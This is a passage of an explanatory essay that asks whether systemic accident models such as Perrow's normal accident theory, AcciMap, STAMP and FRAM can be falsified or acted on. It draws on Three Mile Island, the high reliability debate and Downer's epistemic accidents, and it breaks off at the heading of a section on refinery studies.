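# Are systemic accident models unfalsifiable or unactionable? The objections, the replies and the evidence

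## What do systemic accident models claim, and what are the objections?

A systemic accident model explains accidents by how the parts of a whole system interact, including people, companies and regulators as well as machines. The older and still more familiar approach looks for the component that broke or the person who made the mistake. Sociologists, engineers and psychologists have built several systemic models since the early 1980s. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, found that researchers had used them mostly on accidents in aviation, shipping, rail, public health and mining. Critics complain that the models can't be tested because they can accommodate any accident, and that they give investigators little to fix. Both complaints are easier to follow with an example, usually the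 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

### Three Mile Island, told twice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as a sequence of events. It began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while the control room instruments showed it closed. Cooling water poured out as steam. The operators saw plenty of water in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed the core was covered too. They cut back the emergency cooling water, the water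 level around the core dropped, and the core overheated.

This is an event-chain model of the accident, in which each event leads to the next. Such a model makes it easy to pick out but-for causes, the conditions without which the accident would not have happened. In *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA) identifies three, saying the morning would have been a minor inconvenience for the owners if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed and shut a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. Instead, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of what the cooling system held. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, gave the shortest chain. At a press conference two months after the accident, it argued that one piece of equipment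 had failed, that the plant had the means to cope with the failure, and that the real cause was the operators' departure from correct procedure.

Charles Perrow, an organisational theorist who had written a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, rejected that account in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He looked at what the operators could have known. The relief valve's indicator showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed. The valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe, which might have revealed the fault, were unreliable. No gauge showed the water level in the core. Someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, and the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) records that both lines of backup feedwater were out of service when the main supply failed. So many alarms went off that the operators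 had to silence some.

During the accident, pressure was low in the core and high in the pressurizer, which puzzled even experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the builder. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they throttled the emergency water, as they had been trained to do. Some of the company's specialists had the same fear. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also throttled the water eighteen months earlier, when the same type of relief valve stuck open there. They found the fault in time, and their plant was running at about nine per cent of its capacity. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox sent out new instructions that favoured keeping the water on. Perrow reports that these proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that a revision brought them closer to the old ones.

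Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the four produced readings that were correct but misleading, and people who followed their training made matters worse. Perrow thinks it hardly matters which failure came first, since the harm came from how they combined.

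The parties did not even agree on how many things had gone wrong. Babcock & Wilcox admitted to one equipment failure. The NRC's bulletin, written eight days after the accident, listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures, and Perrow counted four. They disagreed about what should count as a failure, which the physical evidence alone does not settle, rather than about whether the valve had stuck.

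### What each model takes an accident to be

Perrow built the analysis into normal accident theory (NAT), the theory that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can interact in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if there is so little slack between parts that a disturbance in one quickly affects others. In a system with both properties, several failures, even small ones, can interact in a way that no designer anticipated, and the disturbance spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a system accident or a normal accident. "Normal" means built into the system, and Perrow expects such accidents to be rare. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks people could prevent them. The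 category of system accidents is narrower than the theory's reputation suggests. Perrow excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

Complexity and coupling can vary separately, which gives Perrow a chart with four quadrants. A chemical plant is complex partly because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread by a route nobody anticipated. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A dam is just as easy to understand, but it is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed part from the rest. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher and most mistaken decisions can wait or be reversed. A 2010 report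 from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes the form of organisation that Perrow's argument requires in each quadrant. The table combines these forms with Perrow's examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: centralise | Nuclear plant: centralise and decentralise at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: either will work | University: decentralise |

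Perrow thinks accidents are inevitable in the nuclear plant's quadrant, where systems combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Only the people closest to the process can make sense of an unexpected interaction, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. But a fast-spreading disturbance needs a rapid, coordinated response, which requires control from the top. He considers it difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to provide both. Where such a system could also kill hundreds of people in one accident, he recommends abandoning it, shrinking it, or redesigning it with simpler interactions and more slack.

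The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treats an accident as a loss of control over a hazardous physical process, made possible by ordinary decisions at many levels of society. Competition pushes everyone to save money and effort, and each saving can look sensible to the person who makes it. Over time the organisation migrates toward the boundary of safe performance, until an ordinary act takes it past that boundary. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who dealt with the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable each made reasonable local choices, but none of them could see how those choices would combine.

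AcciMap, the diagram that goes with this view, arranges the contributing factors by level, from government and regulators at the top, through company and technical management, down to the physical process and the equipment. An analyst who drew one for Three Mile Island would put the stuck valve near the bottom. The analyst would put Babcock & Wilcox higher up, because a warning about Davis-Besse drifted between its departments for months. The NRC would go above that, because in November 1977 it received an engineer's memo describing very nearly the accident that followed and did not share it.

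Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards accidents as failures of control. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which safety depends on constraints on what the system may do. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those constraints. The controls include procedures, management and law as well as software and valves. Leveson's clearest illustration is a chemical reactor in England in which a computer regulated the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. Catalyst had just gone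 into the reactor and the computer had only begun to turn up the cooling water, which therefore stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

Every component in that plant, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson calls this a "system accident", a term she takes from Perrow but defines differently. For Perrow, a system accident is an unforeseen interaction of several failures. Leveson suggests that multiple and cascading component failures might still count as component failure accidents, and reserves "system accident" for harmful interactions between parts that need not have failed. Investigators could therefore classify the same accident differently depending on which definition they use.

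Analysts apply STAMP through two procedures. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is for accidents that have already happened. The analyst draws the control structure and looks for constraints that nobody enforced, control actions that went wrong, and feedback that was inadequate or missing. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island would be an obvious case of missing feedback. In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst looks for the same kinds of problems before an accident happens.

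The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, is the model furthest from the search for a broken part. Hollnagel (2007) attributes accidents to unexpected combinations of actions rather than to failed actions. Working conditions never quite match the plan, so people make approximate adjustments, which are why work usually succeeds. On the method's official site, *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* states that things go right and go wrong in basically the same way. Functional resonance occurs when ordinary variations in several functions combine to produce an unexpectedly large effect. A FRAM analysis maps a system's functions and how their variability might combine. Such an analysis of Three Mile Island would focus on the throttling of the emergency water, an adjustment that protects the plant under other conditions.

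Researchers have applied some of these approaches much more often than others. Hulme and colleagues found 20 journal articles published between 1990 and July 2018 that applied AcciMap to accidents, six that applied CAST and four that applied FRAM.

### Theory, model and method

These approaches include theories, models and methods, but people often treat them as rivals of the same kind, and much of the argument about them goes wrong as a result. A theory is a general claim about the world. A model is a description of how accidents are caused, which directs an investigator's attention to some things and away from others. A method is a procedure that analysts carry out.

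NAT is the theory that systems with certain properties will have accidents of a certain sort whatever their managers do, and this could turn out to be false. STAMP is a model, and CAST and STPA are methods built on it. Leveson's hypothesis behind STAMP is the modest one that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. To refute it, a critic would have to show that systems theory is not useful for this. AcciMap is a method, but it is based on Rasmussen's claim about migration toward the boundary, which is a claim about how organisations behave.

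FRAM is the awkward case because it is now presented as a method. Hollnagel recorded the change of name in the title of a talk, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (2008). In another talk, Hollnagel (2012) contrasted fitting events onto an existing model with building a new model of the system's functions as the basis for the analysis. FRAM does the latter. According to the publisher's description of Hollnagel's book on it, FRAM is "a method rather than a model" and makes no assumptions about causes or about how a system is organised. If that is right, FRAM contains nothing to refute. Yet the same description lists four founding principles, and at least one of them, that success and failure arise in the same way, looks like a claim about the world. A defender of FRAM can't comfortably hold both that it assumes nothing about causes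 and that this principle is a discovery about them.

The distinction matters because a theory can be false, whereas a method of accident analysis can be unreliable, invalid or useless. A method is reliable to the extent that different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same findings with it. It is valid to the extent that its findings match an independent standard, such as an expert analysis or later events. A method could be both reliable and valid and still produce nothing that anybody can act on.

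The important property for theories is falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Perrow made such a claim in 1981, writing that American nuclear power had had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island and that about sixteen more should be expected in the next five years. Five years with only one or two would have counted against that forecast. The statement that a particular plant will have a serious accident some day is different. It might be true, but no safety record, however good, could count against it, because the accident could still be coming even after fifty years without one.

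A testable claim can also become untestable. This would happen to Perrow's forecast if its defenders were free to decide what counts as a "near accident" after the five years are up, because they could then always find sixteen of them.

### Four objections

Critics of NAT say that it cannot be refuted. One standing objection listed by SINTEF is that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test properly against evidence. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) makes the same complaint about the definitions, and quotes Perrow's own admission that the placing of industries on the chart may be circular. It also describes a long stand-off with a rival school, which studies organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Each side could take the same record as support. For example, the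 political scientist Scott Sagan collected a series of alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons, which a reader who favours Perrow can attribute to luck and a reader from the rival school to safeguards that held.

Another objection is that the explanation fits any outcome. Critics make this objection about explanations of single accidents rather than general laws, mainly against FRAM and Rasmussen's idea of a slow migration toward danger. After an accident, an analyst can go back through the working day and find adjustments, shortcuts and variations that combined to produce it. But the day before, which ended without an accident, was presumably full of them too. If success and failure come from the same source, critics ask, what in the explanation would have been different had the day ended well?

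Perrow pointed out that operators' judgements are often labelled errors only after the fact. He also noted that when investigators find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident, they blame A and B without looking at plants that had both and ran safely. Critics argue that systemic analysts make the same mistake with longer lists of conditions.

The objection that analysts disagree applies to methods. If two competent people apply AcciMap or CAST to the same accident and identify different causes, the findings reflect the analysts at least as much as the accident. AcciMap is the most open to this objection because it gives analysts no fixed list of failure types. CAST has such a list but still leaves a great deal to judgement. FRAM also leaves a great deal to judgement, since the analyst decides what the functions are.

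Leveson had already made the same objection to event chains. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia asked to fly the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo. One of the pilots then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a beacon near Bogotá instead, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven ways to explain why the request was followed by the wrong turn, among them a crew that skipped a check, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training at the airline and the lack of an international standard. All seven are plausible, and choosing only one may reflect the investigator's views more than the facts of the crash. Leveson also calls the choice of a first event arbitrary and says that a "root cause" depends on the investigator's stopping rule, the stated or unstated rule for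 when to look no further back. An investigator using a systemic method considers all seven explanations, but it is an empirical question whether two analysts using such a method would produce more similar lists.

The remaining objection is that the findings suggest no practical fix. In the case of NAT, critics complain of fatalism. SINTEF reports that some critics find the advice to discard whole technologies too pessimistic or politically unacceptable. It also reports that the theory yields no simple way to monitor the risk of a major accident, because complexity and decentralisation are hard to measure. Leveson is less pessimistic, and *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the Understanding Society blog, notes that she examines the same features of system accidents as Perrow with much more confidence.

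The complaint against STAMP and AcciMap is that they are too broad. Babcock & Wilcox's explanation of Three Mile Island, that the operators were at fault, implied a remedy, because the company could change their instructions. A map that runs from a valve up to the national regulator shows dozens of places to intervene but no obvious order in which to address them, and many are outside the authority of whoever commissioned the investigation. A plant manager can order a better valve indicator, but it is much less clear what the manager should do about commercial pressure that has been moving the whole industry toward the limits of safe practice.

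## Can normal accident theory be proved wrong?

Perrow's 1981 forecast of about sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants in five years could have been proved wrong. If sixteen was the right number to expect and the events were independent, the chance of seeing two or fewer was about 1 in 60,000. But people who cite normal accident theory (NAT) usually mean its general claim that a complex and tightly coupled system will have a system accident sooner or later. Critics call this general claim irrefutable.

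### What a clean record can show

In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) looked for assumptions that would protect the theory from any counterexample, and found two. One is that a normal accident could still happen in the future, however long the record without one. The other is that an analyst can potentially define the system so that a normal accident did or did not take place. They concluded that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable.

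If normal accident theory is only that an accident will happen eventually, a clean record can't refute it, because one could still happen later. Adding a rate makes the theory testable. Suppose the claim is that the systems it describes have at least one accident per 1,000 system-years, where a system-year is one system running for one year. A hundred plants running for fifty years supply 5,000 system-years, so we should expect at least five accidents. If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate r, the probability of having none in T system-years is e^(−rT). At the lowest rate the claim allows, that is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, and at higher rates it is even smaller. Anyone who still held the claim after 5,000 accident-free system-years would have to believe that something this unlikely had happened.

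The table gives the probability of a clean record for this rate and two lower ones.

| Accident rate | 1,000 system-years | 5,000 system-years | 20,000 system-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 system-years | 37% | 0.7% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 per 10,000 system-years | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 per million system-years | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

An accident-free record can't refute the claim that the accident rate is above zero, so a defender of the theory can always propose a lower rate. But a long record does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. As a rule of thumb, T system-years without an accident make rates above 3/T hard to defend, because at a rate of 3/T the chance of seeing no accidents is e^(−3), or about 5%.

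Perrow classes nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled systems, and Leveson and colleagues object that none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. If a country's whole arsenal is one system, that record is weak evidence against him, because sixty years without an accidental detonation only make it hard to believe in a rate above one every twenty years. If each warhead is a system, the same record covers many thousands of system-years and sets a much lower limit on the rate per warhead. The choice of system boundary therefore affects how much evidence there is, as well as how accidents are classified.

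### Where the system ends

Perrow's entry *Accidents, Normal* illustrates the boundary problem. Dioxins contaminated an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, and the sociologist Lee Clarke studied how public and private organisations responded. Perrow classes the contamination as a simple component failure accident. But the organisations then fought over its cause, the risk, who was responsible and who should control the cleanup, and their dealings were complex and sometimes tightly coupled, so that one failure led to another. Perrow concludes that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. Both verdicts may be right, since one is about the building and the other is about the organisations. However, if analysts can choose the boundary afterwards, they can probably find a system accident in any disaster with a messy aftermath.

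Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, classed the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident. They took the financial sector as the system and unusually high mortgage defaults as the component failure, which set off interactions that financial elites and government officials were poorly equipped to control. Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, a chapter in the same volume, accepted that finance was complex and tightly coupled but denied that the case fitted his theory, because key people had known what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. In his view, complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences wider. Palmer and Maher also discuss wrongdoing, but as one of the things that shaped the system and its collapse. All three writers therefore agree that finance had the properties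 that are supposed to determine where the theory applies, but they disagree about whether the meltdown was a normal accident.

It would help if analysts measured complexity and coupling before they looked at any accidents. In a footnote to his chart of industries, which Leveson and colleagues reprint, Perrow warns that he may instead have placed some systems by a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. For instance, if air traffic control causes few accidents, one assumes that it can't be very complex and tightly coupled, and then looks for evidence of that. Because he built the scheme by examining many of these systems, he writes, "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". As tests, he suggests examining systems that are not on the chart, defining the concepts more rigorously, and trying to place the existing systems differently.

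The circularity matters most when someone has to explain a good safety record. According to *Accidents, Normal*, almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have avoided disasters by becoming more linear or more loosely coupled. Air traffic control seems to be a real example. Perrow says that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the system, and Leveson and colleagues describe it as divided into sectors, with controlled handovers between them and enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Anyone can check those features without knowing how many aircraft have crashed. The explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a system had become looser were its lack of accidents.

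Leveson and colleagues propose assessing particular designs rather than whole industries. They point out that Perrow lists space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also suspect that he generalised from American nuclear plants, which had long followed one basic design for political reasons, and they think his chart fails to show which industries have the most accidents. Their proposal would make the theory easier to test, but it would give up the theory's simple judgements about whole technologies.

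### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins is one of the longest-standing critics of NAT. *The limits of normal accident theory* (Hopkins, 1999) objected that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its ill-defined concepts make it unclear which accidents those are, and that it is of very limited use for policy. Hopkins also thought it was wrong in some crucial respects. This differs from Silvast and Kelman's complaint that NAT is irrefutable, since nobody can show an irrefutable claim to be wrong. The two complaints are compatible if they concern different claims. The claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others could be false, but no observation could contradict the claim that each of them will have one some day.

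His remaining objection was to attempts to enlarge the theory with ideas about interest groups, power and the sociology of organisations. He argued that these ideas replace the theory rather than expand it.

Normal accident theory grew out of Three Mile Island, so the small size of its category would matter less if that accident clearly belonged in it. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argued that it does not, and that management failures readily explain the accident, as they do a wide variety of other disasters. He was most interested in failures to pass on information. A National Academies volume similarly attributes the accident to awkward machinery, operators who lacked training or competence, and a style of regulation that left managers complacent about their own duties. Hopkins added that Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators,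 and that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

The history of the accident supports him. Someone had described most of it in advance, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable. Babcock & Wilcox had received a warning about the similar incident at Davis-Besse, and the regulator had the engineer's memo.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist of technology John Downer offers a possible defence. He argues that the small failures behind a normal accident do not stand out beforehand, because every working plant is full of stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured warning lights. They look like warnings only once an accident has shown which of them mattered. This is a fair answer to the claim that the operators should have worried more about a leaking valve, but it does not deal with the memo, which was written without hindsight.

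Downer also expects that a specific normal accident will never recur, and thinks the same plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating the combination of events at Three Mile Island. That may be true of the exact combination, but almost any accident is unique if described in enough detail. The two conditions that drained the core, an open relief valve and throttled emergency water, had already occurred together at Davis-Besse.

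Perrow concedes part of the case. *Accidents, Normal* defines the purest system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, but also says that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow answers that an accident was eventually inevitable even if they had tried. But that is a claim about a well-run plant, and by his own description Three Mile Island was not one. The disagreement affects what to do next. If Hopkins is right, better training and reporting address the central problem, while Perrow called the training, equipment and design changes made after the accident "useful, if minor, steps".

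Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, went further and wrote that NAT fails to explain any real accident. Showing that Three Mile Island doesn't fit the theory would not be enough to establish this. A critic would also have to explain the other nuclear accidents Perrow lists that appear to fit, most of them close calls, and his examples from chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Still, losing its best-known example would seriously weaken a theory that claims to explain so few accidents.

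### The dispute with high reliability researchers

In the 1980s a group centred on the University of California at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought these organisations had found ways to avoid the accidents Perrow considered inevitable. Their approach became known as high reliability theory. According to Sagan, in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, the theory assumes that properly designed and managed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties", not that people are perfectly rational.

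The main disagreement is over Perrow's dilemma between central and decentralised control. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, summarises the high reliability side's answer, which is that leaders can set the premises for decisions centrally and leave the decisions to people on the spot. The organisation can also switch from central to local control when a crisis begins. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

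Leveson and colleagues accept the example but doubt that it generalises. The sailor only has authority to move operations into a state that is almost always safe, because there is little other traffic around a carrier. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and near misses of this kind have happened. The operators at Three Mile Island were more like the pilot, since they thought it was dangerous both to leave the emergency water on and to cut it back. The carrier example shows that Perrow's dilemma has a solution where a simple safe action exists, but it is little evidence about systems without one.

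The two schools also disagree about redundancy, the practice of providing spare parts or people in case one fails. High reliability researchers think it makes systems safer. Perrow and Sagan reply that spares add complexity and encourage risk-taking. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber seal that failed in its booster rocket, but cold weather disabled both seals, and managers had agreed to launch partly because there was a backup. Leveson and colleagues think each school is right about a different kind of system. Spares protect a loosely coupled system against the random failure of a part, but not against a design mistake. Redundancy is also only one way to make a system safer, which weakens Perrow's argument that safety measures defeat themselves.

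High reliability theory is also hard to test. Its researchers chose organisations for their good records and then studied their practices. Leveson and colleagues object that this cannot show that the practices caused the records, since nobody checked whether organisations with bad records did the same things. The chosen organisations also had unusual advantages. Researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flying in bad weather, and both the carriers and air traffic control used technology that had changed slowly and that their staff understood almost completely. Moreover, because the group is defined by its good record, an organisation that has a disaster stops being a member. Hopkins wrote in a 2014 paper that it proved impossible to identify real examples on which to test or refine the theory.

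Haavik finds that the debate has persisted without much progress, which is unsurprising when each side is protected in this way. Some of the disagreement may not be real. Perrow says system accidents are inevitable but rare, and a high reliability researcher could accept that while maintaining that good management makes them rarer still. Until both sides specify how rare they expect these accidents to be, the same accident record will fit both positions.

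In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested normal accident theory on the American nuclear weapons system, where high reliability should have been possible if it was possible anywhere. Accident prevention had the highest political priority there, and the staff were disciplined, well trained and isolated from ordinary civilian life. Sagan used formerly classified archives to uncover a series of close calls behind the system's apparently excellent record. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

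Perrow's supporters will notice the bear, the faulty alarm and the last-minute drive onto the runway, while high reliability theorists will notice that somebody checked, that the aircraft did not leave, and that more than one further thing would have had to go wrong before a war began. Some near misses are less ambiguous. A day or two after the bear incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it but did not fire. No American safeguard was responsible for their restraint. If researchers wrote down in advance which safeguard should catch each kind of error, they could count how often it did and how often something outside the organisation prevented the disaster instead. A high count of outside rescues would be evidence against high reliability theory.

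The near misses Sagan studied are not necessarily evidence for NAT. Perrow reports that Sagan compared them with both theories and found high reliability theory inadequate. But Sagan also attributed them to the limits of human reasoning and the interests of the groups involved, which made training ineffective and kept organisations from learning. Those causes could also operate in a simple, loosely coupled organisation, so Hopkins's objection to enlarged versions of the theory applies here. The near misses are strong evidence that the safety record made the people who ran the system look better than they should have, but weaker evidence that complexity and coupling were to blame.

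### The accidents Perrow leaves out

Perrow's own exclusions are a good answer to the charge that every accident counts as a normal one under NAT. He excluded *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and later the financial crisis. Chernobyl is the strongest example because it was a nuclear plant, so he could easily have claimed it as a normal accident.

Excluding cases from normal accident theory is a poor answer to the charge that nothing could refute it, because an excluded case does not count against it. Perrow expects component failure accidents to be far more common than system accidents, even in nuclear plants, so the next nuclear accident will be consistent with his theory whichever kind it is.

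The test for exclusion also depends on a judgement about how badly people behaved, which hindsight can easily bias. Perrow gives an example but doesn't apply it to his own theory. American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before an accident there. Afterwards they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. An investigator who judges this way will find serious mistakes behind almost any accident, and so will classify none as system accidents. A more forgiving investigator could classify the same accidents as system accidents. Perrow seems to have judged Three Mile Island more leniently than Bhopal.

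His discussion of Bhopal, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, is more useful for testing the theory. The American government calculated that the United States had seen 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became a second Bhopal, because a catastrophe also needs the right wind or a spark, people living nearby and a failure to warn them. This explanation makes the theory harder to refute by pointing to an absence of disasters, since there can be none for decades while the danger remains. Releases, however, are frequent enough to count. Seventeen in 20 years is nearly one a year, and at that rate the probability of five years without any is about 1.4%. A forecast about releases could therefore fail within a few years, provided that researchers decided beforehand how to separate system accidents from component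 failures.

### Downer's defence of inevitability

Downer accepts that NAT covers few accidents. He thinks they are an important class that nobody can prevent, and he leaves the rest to other theories. He treats the normal accident as an ideal type, a deliberately pure concept that real cases match only roughly, so a dispute about one case need not damage the idea. Perrow had presented accidents caused by a faulty cargo door latch on the DC-10 airliner as recurring normal accidents, but Downer reclassifies them as component failures because the latch was a single point of failure. This makes the concept tidier, but it also means that a bad fit between the theory and an accident will never count against the theory.

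Downer argues statistically that accidents are inevitable because a system with billions of possible interactions will almost certainly produce some billion-to-one coincidence. With a billion independent opportunities, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%, and with five billion it is over 99%. But if each chance is one in a trillion, a billion opportunities give a probability of only 0.1%. Downer gives no measured values for a real plant, so he is assuming that the coincidence is almost certain.

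His other argument starts from the limits of engineering knowledge. In April 1988 a Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and go no further. The design could withstand cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections. But tiny cracks around a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches. The engineers had never tested the combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salty air that made this possible.

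Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded belief that turned out to be false. A test can reproduce only some features of the world, and the people running it can never be certain that the features they left out don't matter. Downer (2019) presents the argument as a deduction in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. Some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the best-supported beliefs about a system are uncertain, so epistemic accidents must exist.

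Downer admits that any particular example will be open to dispute, and this is true of his own. The official investigators of Flight 243 blamed the airline's maintenance programme. The defences at Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant flooded by a tsunami in 2011, were based on the best seismology available when the plant was designed, but Downer notes that the science may have advanced before the accident.

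The deduction is a good reason to think that no amount of care will reduce the risk of an accident to zero, but it is less successful as a defence of NAT. Flight 243 was the failure of a single structural element, so the argument supports inevitability without relying on complexity and coupling, the properties that Perrow's theory is about. Like the claim that an accident will happen eventually, it also doesn't specify how often accidents will happen.

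Downer's theory has testable consequences. Epistemic accidents should be more common in highly innovative systems. They should recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind them, and become rarer as experience with a stable design accumulates. He attributes the safety of modern airliners to engineers learning from one accident after another, over tens of millions of flights in aircraft whose basic design has changed little. If several radically new designs matched that safety record from their first years in service, that would be evidence against his theory.

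### Teaching a theory that may be a truism

Silvast and Kelman still want engineers and operators to learn the theory. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not accept it as one and so keeps setting itself up for catastrophic failures. This argument is reasonable if some people believe that a technology cannot fail. Downer thinks nuclear policy is an example, because reactors would probably not be politically acceptable unless decision-makers completely ignored the possibility of catastrophic accidents. Showing that the probability is above zero is enough to correct someone who treats it as zero. But an engineer who already expects one major accident per million years of operation will learn nothing from hearing that accidents are inevitable. Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies requires an estimate of how often they will fail and how much harm they will do.

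*Normal incidents* (2023), a blog post, keeps even less of the theory. It accepts that other theories have superseded Perrow's but retains the idea that an incident can arise from normal work, even when everyone involved used judgement that was reasonable at the time. An investigator who adopts this idea stops looking for the person who erred and asks how ordinary work led to the incident, and why it usually does not. Perrow meant something different by "normal", and the post's version recommends a way of investigating but makes no predictions. That way of investigating will sometimes be the wrong place to start. For example, an investigator who assumed that everyone in finance had acted reasonably before 2008 would have missed what Perrow considered the main cause of the crisis.

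## What have tests of systemic theories found?

Few researchers took up Perrow's suggestion that they test his chart with stricter concepts and new cases. He published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, and in 2001 *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* still described itself as one of very few tests of the theory. It belongs to a series of refinery studies by Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University, which are the most direct attempt to check the theory against counts of accidents. Comparing whole industries is a cruder approach.

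### Accident records across industries

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with the safety records of the industries on it and found a poor match. Perrow classes aircraft, nuclear weapons and military early warning as complex and tightly coupled. If he is right, they argue, these systems should have more accidents than the rest, but airlines have a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is relatively low on the chart and has always been dangerous. They also object that Perrow puts manufacturing in the lowest quadrant, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This last example is unfair, because Perrow treats chemical plants as complex systems and takes many of his own cases from them.

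Leveson and colleagues also explain why such comparisons prove little. A high-temperature oil refinery is more dangerous than a teddy bear factory, however simply either is arranged, because it can release far more energy and toxic material. Perrow observed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, without being high-risk, which he attributed to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery could have many nonlinear interactions and still be safe. Comparing likelihoods also requires first defining the event in question, and a roof fall in a mine is a different event from an air crash.

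Industries also lack a common unit of exposure. Suppose that airlines have one fatal accident for every five million flights and make 35 million flights a year. Each passenger is very safe, yet the industry has seven fatal accidents a year. We can't use either number to judge whether flying is safer than running a dam, because a dam makes no flights and may stand for a century. Governments and companies also spend heavily on safety where they expect disasters, so aviation's good record could mean that complexity does little harm, or that decades of effort have offset the harm it does.

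### Wolf's refineries

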